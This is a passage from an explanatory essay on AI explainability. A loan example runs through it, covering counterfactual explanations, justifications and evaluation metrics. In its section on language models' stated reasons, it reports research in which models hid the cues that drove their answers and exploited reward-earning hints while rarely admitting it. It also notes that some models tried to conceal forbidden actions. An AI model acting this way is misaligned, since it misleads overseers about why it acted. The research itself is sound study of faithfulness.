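| Realism | The altered input could belong to a real case |
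| Feasibility | This particular person could make the change |

No counterfactual for A is best on every criterion. An income of 60,000 is the closest and changes only one input, but it requires a 50% raise. A could instead earn 50,000 and repay 3,250 of the debt, which would bring the debt ratio to 17.5 and the score to 0. This changes two inputs and has a distance of 2.25 instead of 2.0, but many people would find it easier.

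The nearest valid application also leaves no room for error because it is exactly on the cut-off. If A reaches an income of 59.5 and nothing else changes, the bank refuses again. Advice with a safety margin would be more dependable, but further from A's original application.

The conflict between closeness and realism is most obvious with images. Changing an image too slightly for people to notice can make a network label it as something else. Wachter and colleagues observe that these altered images, normally used to attack networks, are also counterfactuals. They are extremely close to the original but nearly worthless as explanations, apparently because they fall just outside the range of real images. A useful counterfactual must therefore be realistic as well as close to the original.

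Often several counterfactuals are about equally good. For example, a debt ratio of 5 is exactly as far from the original case as a debt ratio of 25 with no missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set, since a single counterfactual might involve something the person can't change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that having several is hard to avoid. It divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist for a given decision, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally too hard to compute exactly, except in restricted cases, such as when every input is yes or no.

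### Assumptions behind the advice

Somebody has to choose which of these counterfactuals A receives. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that make this choice look more objective than it is.

Counterfactual explanations can assume that a change in an input corresponds to a clear action, which is not always true. An applicant told by a bank to increase their income could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change jobs. If the model also counts length of employment, a new job resets that input to zero, and the applicant may still be rejected despite earning the recommended amount. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both inputs and may need less income than the bank said. The bank might not have mentioned length of employment, so the applicant would have no reason to protect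 it.

Another assumption is that the spread of the training data makes different inputs comparable. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula, but its customers' incomes are more similar, with a typical spread of 5. A's raise of 20,000 now has a distance of 4.0, and the nearest counterfactual becomes a debt ratio of 5. The two lenders would give A different advice even though the decision rule and A's circumstances are the same. Barocas and colleagues argue that the scale should reflect how much money, time or effort a change would take. That differs between applicants, and a bank can rarely know it.

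Thirdly, the advice accounts only for the loan, but A has other concerns. A model that rewards long employment might lead someone to stay in a job and give up better health insurance elsewhere. A higher income would also improve A's life in ways that repaying debt might not, so it could be the better choice even if it were further from A's current situation.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, consistently rewards movement in the recommended direction, and gives only two possible answers. Banks retrain credit models regularly. If A spent two years reaching an income of 60 and the bank had meanwhile cut the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.04, A's score would be −0.2, even with the lower debt ratio. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank would have to lend to A anyway. This would protect A, but the bank might have to follow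 a rule that no longer predicts repayment.

A model might also score applicants with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target would do worse. Lenders decide on interest rates as well as on whether to lend, so an applicant who wants a cheap loan may learn only how to qualify for an expensive one.

Barocas and colleagues also see a conflict between helping applicants and respecting them. To pick the most useful counterfactual, the bank would need to know about A's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade A's privacy. With less information, the bank has to guess what is best for A, or it may choose the explanation that is best for itself. Emphasizing what applicants can change may also hide that the decision depended mostly on something they can't, such as race.

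Offering more counterfactuals would reduce the bank's power over the choice, but it would also reveal the model. If A knows that the rule is a weighted sum, the first two successful changes show that 20,000 of income is worth as much as 25 points of debt ratio. Adding the last one shows that a missed payment is worth 20 points. These three counterfactuals are enough to reconstruct the bank's entire lending rule. Reconstructing a network would take many more, but the bank would face the same trade-off.

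### Why similar people can receive opposite advice

People generally expect applicants with nearly identical files to receive nearly identical explanations, a property researchers call robustness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no method can provide both robustness and useful advice.

Suppose each person can change their inputs by at most some distance δ. An explanation is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some change within that distance would achieve the person's goal, it points in the direction of such a change. It is *robust* if it is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the inputs change gradually. Under mild conditions, for any way of measuring what people want from the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method meets both requirements.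 This theorem applies to counterfactuals as well as attributions, because the difference between the altered inputs and the real ones is also a list with one number for each input.

A simple case shows why. Imagine a bank that grants loans of up to 5,000 because it can afford to lose them, and loans of 15,000 or more because it secures them against property. It refuses everything in between. With the amount in thousands, its score could be

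f(amount) = |amount − 10| − 5

and it would lend when this is 0 or more. Suppose applicants are willing to change the amount by up to 6,000. Someone who asks for 8,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the explanation must be negative. Someone who asks for 12,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so it must be positive. If the explanation changes continuously between them, it must pass through zero somewhere between 9,000 and 11,000. Zero means no advice, but everyone in that range could get a loan by moving either way.

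Nearest counterfactuals avoid recommending zero change by switching abruptly from one direction to the other. The bank would advise a person who asked for 9,900 to request 4,900 less, and one who asked for 10,100 to request 4,900 more. Both pieces of advice are correct. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first when it conflicts with robustness, which requires similar applicants to get similar advice.

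The loan model doesn't have this problem. If it accepts two applications, it also accepts any mixture of them. Fokkema and colleagues proved that under this condition the nearest counterfactual, by straight-line distance, is always unique and changes smoothly. They expect the conflict in most more complex models, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with a squared input added. One remedy is to give people every direction that works instead of one. The applicants for 9,900 and 10,100 would then both learn that they could ask for either more or less. For a model with many inputs, such a list could be long, and it would expose more of the model.

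### What people learn from counterfactuals

Few supporters of counterfactuals have tested the claim, which they often make, that counterfactuals match the way people naturally think about causes. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review in which 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any test with users, and about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method.

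One experiment had 127 participants and an imaginary app that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person had eaten. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases. After each guess, they saw the right answer with a message that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without any help.

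| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly better than the control group, by about two cases in every 40. The causal group fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. The groups differed much more in satisfaction and trust than in accuracy. People who had read counterfactuals scored significantly higher on both than those who had read causal explanations, but not significantly higher than those who had read no explanation.

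Counterfactuals helped a little, and counterfactual and causal explanations differed most clearly in how people felt about them. The causal sentences were a rather weak comparison, because each repeated a fact that participants could already see, while the counterfactual added a new number. A causal explanation that gave the general rule might have done better.

Participants also learned more about gender and whether the person had eaten than about the three numerical inputs, whichever message they read. This matters for credit decisions, where most inputs are amounts. A might learn more easily from "if you had no missed payments" than from "if your debt ratio were 5", even though only the second change would have reversed A's refusal.

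Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated insulin app, which found a wider gap between how well people felt they understood the app and how well they performed. People who were told why the app had given one answer rather than another reported understanding it better, but they predicted its answers no better than people who got no explanation. They also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

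### Whether language models know what would change their answers

Language models can write counterfactuals about their own answers. If a bank used one to assess applications, an employee could ask it what would have changed its answer about A. The employee could then check the reply by making that change to the application and submitting it again.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, could revise a question so that they would then give a different, specified answer. One model correctly solved a puzzle about the weight of a box of sweets, answering 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the puzzle so that the answer would be 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and when it was given the revised puzzle afresh, it answered 26. On mathematical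 problems like this, most of the models gave the target answer less than 10% of the time. They did much better on most other tasks, such as judging the tone of a film review.

On the mathematical problems, models were also far more likely to give the target answer when the earlier request for it was still in their context, so a fair check needs a new conversation.

Reversing an answer is a low standard, however, because an extreme change to the inputs usually does it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also tested how close counterfactuals were to the original case. They gave seven models simple tasks with two to four inputs, such as predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They then asked each model for a prediction on every possible combination of inputs,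 which showed exactly where its answer changed and therefore which counterfactual was nearest.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that reversed its own answer. But the changes were larger than necessary, by an average of 16% to 50% of the full range of the data, depending on the task. When asked to change a house so that it would predict a high price, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with every input at its maximum. This would be like the bank advising applicant A to have an enormous income and no debt.

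When asked for the smallest change that would reverse their answer, the models often made changes that were too small. On a task about people's incomes, this request cut the average share of counterfactuals that reversed the answer from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task. The models that reason at length before answering could compare distances almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for them. In 30 samples of one model's written reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own behaviour. The model treated the decision boundary, where its answer would change, as though it belonged to another system. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

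Larger models do better on some measures of counterfactual self-explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) compared ten models from two families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose relationship the models had to judge. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that reversed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human readers had marked as important. These findings don't contradict the earlier result, because the researchers measured how much of the text stayed the same and could not compare it with the smallest edit that would have worked.

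Researchers also asked each model to name its main reasons first and then change only those. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, which made the explanations look better. But the edits reversed the model's answer less often, so the explanations were less accurate about the model.

Ordinary explanations can also carry information about counterfactuals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They found that reading a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations prevented 11% to 37% of the errors the predictors would otherwise have made. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four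 men rather than swerve into four women, saying its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Language models can also learn to predict their own behaviour better. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary use, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The researchers used thousands of these experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The trained models improved substantially, including on kinds of prompts not used in their training.

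Karvonen and colleagues gave another AI system three tools for reading a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoders described earlier. With these tools, the system predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

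Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by making the edit and checking whether the output changes. The test is worth repeating several times because the model may not give the same answer every time.

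## Justification: whether the outcome can be defended

Applicant A can confirm that an income of 60,000 would have secured the loan and still think the bank is wrong to require that much. The bank needs a justification to answer that complaint. Miller, following Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), defines a justification as an explanation of why a decision is good, which need not describe the process that led to it.

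The bank could have an explanation without a justification, or a justification without an explanation, though ordinary usage mixes the two. *Asking Why in AI* starts from the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. The loan formula fully explains A's score of −1.0, but it doesn't show that a missed payment should lower anyone's score by 0.8 points. And if the bank had refused people by lottery, a loan officer could still defend refusing A by pointing to A's debts.

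*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a refused loan to illustrate the difference between explanation and justification. If a bank tells an applicant that their income is too low to cover the instalments, it has explained the refusal, but the applicant may well ask who set the threshold. To justify the refusal, the bank could add that it wants to keep people from taking on risks they cannot bear, and that it derived the threshold from statistics and regulatory guidelines. A reasonable applicant could accept this justification even if they disliked the result.

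A justification can also fail because the two sides hold different standards. Tajouri and colleagues examined Parcoursup, the French platform that matches school-leavers with university places and leads to about 23,000 appeals a year. Its designers defend it as lawful, and rejected applicants mostly don't dispute that. They believe a good student deserves the course of their choice, so proof that the platform is lawful does not address their complaint.

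### What the bank has to defend

The bank may have to justify believing the model's output, refusing this particular person, or using the model at all. These need different evidence.

The model gives A a 27% chance of repaying. To justify believing that figure, the bank could show that about 27% of past borrowers with similar scores repaid. But it has the least repayment data on people like A, because it refuses most of them.

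Even a correct estimate does not settle whether to lend. The bank can expect to profit from a loan if

probability of repayment × profit on a repaid loan > probability of default × loss on a default

A cut-off of one half therefore makes commercial sense only if a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns. If a default costs five times as much, the bank needs a repayment probability of at least 5/6, or a score of about 1.6. On those figures A's refusal is easy to defend, but the bank's policy of lending to anyone who scores 0 is not.

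To defend using the formula at all, the bank has to compare it with the alternatives, such as experienced loan officers or a different model. The bank would need to know how often each makes mistakes, who suffers from them, and whether people can get them corrected.

Suppose A never missed a payment, and the bank recorded one by mistake. The correct score is −0.2, which gives a repayment probability of about 0.45. The bank had no good reason to believe the figure of 0.27, although the model calculated it correctly from the recorded data. The refusal still follows from the bank's rule, but the bank must defend it by A's income and debts alone. If the same mistake led the bank to refuse an applicant with an income of 44,000 and an otherwise identical file, the bank could not defend the refusal, because its own rule would have granted the loan on the correct record. One such mistake is little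 reason to reject the formula, but frequent mistakes, or the lack of any way to correct them, would be a serious argument against it.

### From medical reasons to written justifications

MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could print the rule it was using, but a rule usually did not include the medical reason for it. A program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, could likewise list its steps but not justify them, because its programmers had not encoded the medical knowledge behind those steps. In 1983 William Swartout described XPLAIN, a system that grew out of the digitalis program and kept the medical reasons.

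Swartout gave XPLAIN facts about the heart and general principles of treatment. XPLAIN used them to write the advisory program and recorded which facts had led to which steps. If a doctor asked why the program lowered the digitalis dose for a patient with high calcium, XPLAIN could give the reason that calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. This reason both justified and explained the lower dose, because XPLAIN had used it to write the rule. The loan model's −0.8 came from fitting past loans, not from a reason of this kind, so the bank has to look for a defence of it afterwards.

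*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks et al., 2016) distinguishes introspective systems, which explain how a neural network reached its output, from justification systems, which show how the evidence fits the output. If a network classifies a bird as a Western Grebe, an introspective explanation might be that filter 2 has a high activation, while a justification might be that the bird has red eyes.

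Hendricks and colleagues built a program that justifies a classifier's labels. It takes a photograph of a bird and the species label the classifier gave it, then writes a sentence about features that are both visible in the photograph and typical of that species. The sentence might correctly mention the bird's red eyes even if the classifier relied on the water behind the bird. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) calls the results "post-hoc rationalizations". It also describes a small change that makes the program justify any label the user chooses, including one the classifier did not pick.

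*Attentive Explanations* (2016) presents a system that tries to justify its answers and also give evidence of how it reached them. It might justify an answer by writing that a man is on a snowy hill wearing skis, and also mark the parts of the picture it attended to.

Biran carried out the main early test of whether justifications help people. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, wrote a program that turns a linear model's weights into a short text about the evidence. For each input, the program compares two quantities:

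effect = weight × value in this case

importance = weight × average value among past cases of the predicted kind

If past defaulters had missed two payments on average, missed payments would typically add 1.6 points towards a prediction of default. If an applicant with no missed payments were still refused, the program would report that important evidence for default is missing, and a loan officer might then doubt the prediction. The program also adds short definitions from Wikipedia to show readers why an input might matter.

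Biran and McKeown tested the program on a model that used 23 inputs to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over ten trading days. Thirty-three people with no special experience of investing answered 1,948 questions about 487 anonymous stocks. For each question, they saw the prediction alone, with a chart of the main inputs, with the text, or with both, and chose whether to buy the stock.

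| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Share of purchases that rose | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Average return | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Followed the prediction | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Every kind of justification improved people's choices, and people followed the model slightly less often when they had one. Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that justifications helped people notice wrong predictions.

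The improvement in skill is real, but it is much less clear than the rise in satisfaction, and every group did badly. The published figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so someone buying at random could expect to be right about 79% of the time. Even in the group that saw both the chart and the text, only 68% of the stocks people bought went up. Justifications may have helped partly by making timid investors buy more often in a rising market.

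### The case for justification over explanation

Some philosophers and lawyers think the search for explanations has been a distraction. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base their argument on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has an infection, because the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he knew that his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

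Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to give motivating reasons but cannot, because they only fit a simple model to the output afterwards. In a 2022 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such methods to a court clerk who tells a prisoner that the judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The methods also do not give good normative reasons, because a technical approximation does not track what is morally relevant.

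Their model for a better approach is the American appeals court. An appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound. The appeals judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but does not investigate what really caused the decision.

They apply this to Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom could not tell from a list of attributions whether his place is fair. To judge that, people have to weigh his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years of healthy life he could expect, and they may also insist that race never count, whatever the consequences. Suppose the queue consists of 50 older white patients in poor health, followed by 50 young, healthy Black patients, including Tom. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could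 justify this order. They admit that someone might try if a fair lottery had produced it, though they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

They also argue that trust does not require understanding. Scientists still do not fully know how paracetamol works, but people have taken it for decades because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a simple, fully transparent algorithm lowered patients' chances of receiving an organ because they drove a red sports car, patients who understood it would trust it less.

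Babic and colleagues want justifications for only some outputs. A patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to one, but justifying each trade by an automated trading program would make little sense. In cases between these extremes, people could apply for a justification. Babic and colleagues want humans to write the justifications, because a machine trained on opinions can learn what most people think is right but not whether those people are correct.

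In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose a more specific form of disclosure. Under "design publicity", an organisation would publish a system's goal and why it is worth pursuing, how the designers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the system performed in tests. For the loan model, the bank would have to state whether it aims only for profit or also for equal treatment, how it defined a default, and how often the formula is wrong for different groups.

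This information is for A and the public alike. Loi and colleagues object that a counterfactual assumes the inputs it mentions are suitable grounds for a decision. Telling A what income would have been enough doesn't explain why the bank should judge people by income. Counterfactuals can also suggest the wrong moral conclusion. One model may discriminate through postcodes without using race as an input, while another uses race to make its errors more equal between groups. Counterfactuals that mention race would make the second model look worse, though it is fairer.

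Loi and colleagues add that if a model pursues a justifiable goal well enough, and the organisation uses it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even those based on wrong predictions. They draw on John Rawls's idea that a fair procedure can make its results fair. On this view, the bank could justify refusing A even if A would have repaid. The argument covers the missed payment recorded by mistake less easily, because in that case the bank applied its procedure to a file that was not really A's.

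### Whether good reasons are enough

One objection is that nobody can assess the bank's reasons without knowing whether they affected the decision. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company could claim that it hires nearby residents to support the local economy, which is a respectable reason, but it may really be using addresses to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse groups.

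Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but reply that even a false one commits the decision-maker to a claim others can examine. They concede that a court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe. This exception matters more than they allow. The judge's written reasons might be excellent, but the bribe suggests that the decision did not rest on them and that the next one won't either. People who deal with a bank repeatedly have the same interest in its real reasons.

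Miller notes another motive for giving false reasons. If a system's explanations are meant to win trust, its designers may prefer a convincing account to the true one. The bank would then gain A's trust without helping A understand the decision.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that a justification must cite factors that actually influenced the decision, but denies that checking this requires a full account of the underlying mechanism. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, not see scans of the members' brains. Similarly, he thinks a short account of a neural network is often enough to judge its decisions, provided it also reliably predicts the network's behaviour.

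One of his examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME revealed this without showing how the network worked internally. Anyone who knows that snow is not part of a wolf can see that this is a bad reason. Similarly, if a short explanation showed that a risk tool treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, a defendant could challenge the score without seeing the tool's parameters.

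Zerilli suggests that accounts of machines should predict at least as accurately as the reasons people give for their own decisions. He accepts that some cases need more. One model predicted that asthma patients were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Nobody could have judged the model's advice without knowing this. Sometimes no such background knowledge exists, and even a detailed account of the model may not show whether its advice is sound.

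He also argues that these systems are too simple to have ulterior motives, so people can take their "reasons" in good faith. That is plausible for a network that only scores loan applications, but the argument does not apply to the bank that writes the letter. It is also doubtful for recent language models, some of which have tried to conceal forbidden actions.

Zerilli's condition seems the right one for A. If the bank says it refused A because of low income and a missed payment, that explanation should also predict its decisions on other applicants with similar incomes and records. A bank that actually decides by postcode will fail this test once somebody compares enough applicants, but A has only one letter and can't make that comparison.

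### Justifying almost any decision

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how much a single letter justifying a decision is worth when the decision-maker chooses the reasons. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored for risk of reoffending. They set aside 1,235 cases for testing and treated the other 4,937 as public records that anybody could use to check a justification.

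Each justification was a claim that people who share certain features with the defendant are significantly more likely, or less likely, to reoffend than arrested people in general. It could cite at most three features, such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, and could not mention race, age or sex. A defendant who checked the records would find that the claim was true, but the decision-maker had searched every combination of features to find it. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, and the defendant sees only the one that suits the decision.

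Zhou and Joachims then tried to defend four systems. One used the original COMPAS predictions, one ranked defendants only by race, one predicted perfectly who would reoffend, and one decided at random.

| System | Decisions with a usable justification | Agreement across similar cases, race not allowed | Agreement across similar cases, race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.6% | 67% | 69% |
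| Ranking by race | 88.3% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect knowledge | 91.7% | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 83.5% | 50% | 50% |

The racist system could defend 88% of its decisions without mentioning race, almost as many as the system that was always right. In 850 of the 1,235 cases, the decision-maker could have used true statements to justify calling the same person either high-risk or low-risk. A bank with good records could probably do the same, refusing A by citing people with low incomes and a missed payment, or lending to A by citing people who have stayed in one job for years.

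Zhou and Joachims next supposed that auditors could see all the decisions and justifications together. The auditors could then check how often people who fit a justification had received the opposite decision. The rate was about 38% for the racist system, but it was 33% even for the perfect system, because any rule with only three features is crude, so no obvious threshold separates a dishonest justification from an honest simplification.

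The auditors did better when they proposed their own reasons. Once they allowed race as a feature, agreement for the racist system rose from 62% to 92%, while agreement for the other systems hardly changed. This test requires the cases and the decisions, but no explanation or justification from the organisation. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outside access to many decisions protects better against unfair systems than a right to an explanation of the decision in one's own case.

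The experiment supports part of Babic and colleagues' argument, that people should examine patterns of outcomes. But it undermines the appeals court as a model for individual cases. A reviewer who finds a set of reasons true and relevant has learned very little if a search through the records could have produced equally good reasons for the opposite result.

### Language models' stated reasons

Language models can produce justifications without any special program, because people can ask them why they gave an answer. The reply usually reads like a report of what happened inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the circuits that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, and compared them with the model's own report of how it did the sum.

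The model used parallel routes: one estimated the sum, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had probably learned this description from text written by people, separately from how it learned to add during training.

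The reply gives a false explanation of what the model did, but it fully justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the carrying method can see that 95 is correct.

In arithmetic, a mismatch between the model's stated reasons and the real cause of its answer does no harm, since the answer is right either way. The mismatch matters more when the real cause is a bad reason for the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model's stated reasons mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

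Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, mention cues more often. Chua and Evans reported in 2025 that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason this way. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found lower rates the same year, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an answer apparently obtained without permission. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The different results for R1 show that these rates depend heavily on the cues.

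Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Models can also produce conflicting justifications without a planted cue. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues reported asking models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer, sometimes by adjusting the facts. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

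Written reasoning is more dependable when a model cannot solve the problem without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this point in 2025, distinguishing reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer it could have reached anyway. When a model has to write down the many steps a problem requires, an observer can often see what it is doing. Observers will see less as models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps.

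A sensible-sounding reason is therefore weak evidence about why a model gave its answer. Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess A's application, and the model recommends refusal, citing the missed payment. If the bank removes the missed payment, resubmits the application and still gets a refusal, the missed payment may still be a good reason to refuse A, but it did not decide the outcome by itself. The bank should then test A's other details, including ones the model never mentioned, before telling A why the application failed.

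## Metrics: how the other five are measured

If the bank tests a stated reason on many altered applications and counts how often it holds, the count is a metric. Some metrics need people, and a computer can calculate the rest alone. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three settings. They thought the field relied too much on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it".

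In an application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the system's explanations with ones that human colleagues write, which is a demanding standard. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, usually with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would produce a different output. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher chooses and computes a formal property, such as the number of rules in a list.

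| Setting | Possible test at the bank | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real task, real users | Loan officers decide real applications with and without explanations | Whether explanations improve this bank's decisions | Whether they would help with a different task |
| Simplified task, any people | Volunteers predict the model's decisions on invented applicants | Whether people can understand and use the explanations | Whether that understanding leads to better lending |
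| Formal proxy, no people | A computer counts how often a rule matches the model | Whether an explanation has a precisely defined property | Whether anyone benefits from that property |

Real tasks provide the strongest evidence but are slow and expensive, since the bank would have to wait years to learn which borrowers default. Formal proxies take less time and money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of model that people have already shown they can understand. The apartment experiments show the risk of relying on proxies alone. The short visible formula would score well on almost any measure of simplicity, yet it made people worse at correcting the model's worst mistakes.

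*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the metrics that don't require human participants. It identifies 362 publications that introduced such a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure faithfulness. Others measure plausibility, simplicity, stability when the input changes slightly, consistency when the method runs again, the share of cases for which a method can produce an explanation, and computing time. The review also covers the criteria for counterfactuals. The transparency index described earlier is a separate kind of metric, which counts disclosures.

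### Agreement with the model

The simplest measure of a surrogate's faithfulness is how often it gives the same output as the model:

agreement = number of cases with the same output / number of cases

Suppose the bank has five applicants, and an employee proposes two short rules to describe how the loan model treats them. One is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and the other is to refuse anyone with an income under 45.

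| Applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Model | Missed-payment rule | Income rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 1 | −1.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 60 | 20 | 0 | 1.2 | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| C | 30 | 20 | 0 | −0.3 | Refuse | Grant | Refuse |
| D | 70 | 25 | 1 | 0.7 | Grant | Refuse | Grant |
| E | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 | Grant | Grant | Grant |

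The missed-payment rule agrees with the model on three of the five applicants, or 60%, which is no better than a rule that grants every loan. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing any score with that of a naive or random explanation, since few metrics have a threshold for a good score.

The income rule agrees with the model on all five applicants, although it omits two of the model's three inputs. Its explanation for E is misleading. Under the rule, E gets the loan because an income of 45 is just enough. In the model, E's income lowers the score by 0.25 compared with the average applicant, while the low debt ratio adds 0.6 and the clean payment record adds 0.4.

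An analyst could detect this problem by explaining the surrogate and the model separately, then comparing the explanations, for example by counting how many of the most important inputs they share. Dembinsky and colleagues found only three publications that introduced a metric for agreement between explanations, compared with 34 for agreement between outputs.

The bank could also test the rule on new cases, particularly ones that change the inputs it leaves out.

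| Changed application | New score | Model | Income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with no missed payments | −0.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B with a debt ratio of 45 | 0.2 | Grant | Grant |
| C with a debt ratio of 10 | 0.1 | Grant | Refuse |
| D with two missed payments | −0.1 | Refuse | Grant |
| E with a debt ratio of 35 | −0.15 | Refuse | Grant |

Agreement falls from five out of five to two out of five. Both figures depend on which cases the tester chose, so neither is the rule's true faithfulness, and an agreement score means little unless the tester also describes the cases. Real applicants are the right choice for finding out how often the rule will mislead the bank's customers, while changed applications are better for finding out whether the rule describes the model's reasoning.

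### Deletion, insertion and retraining
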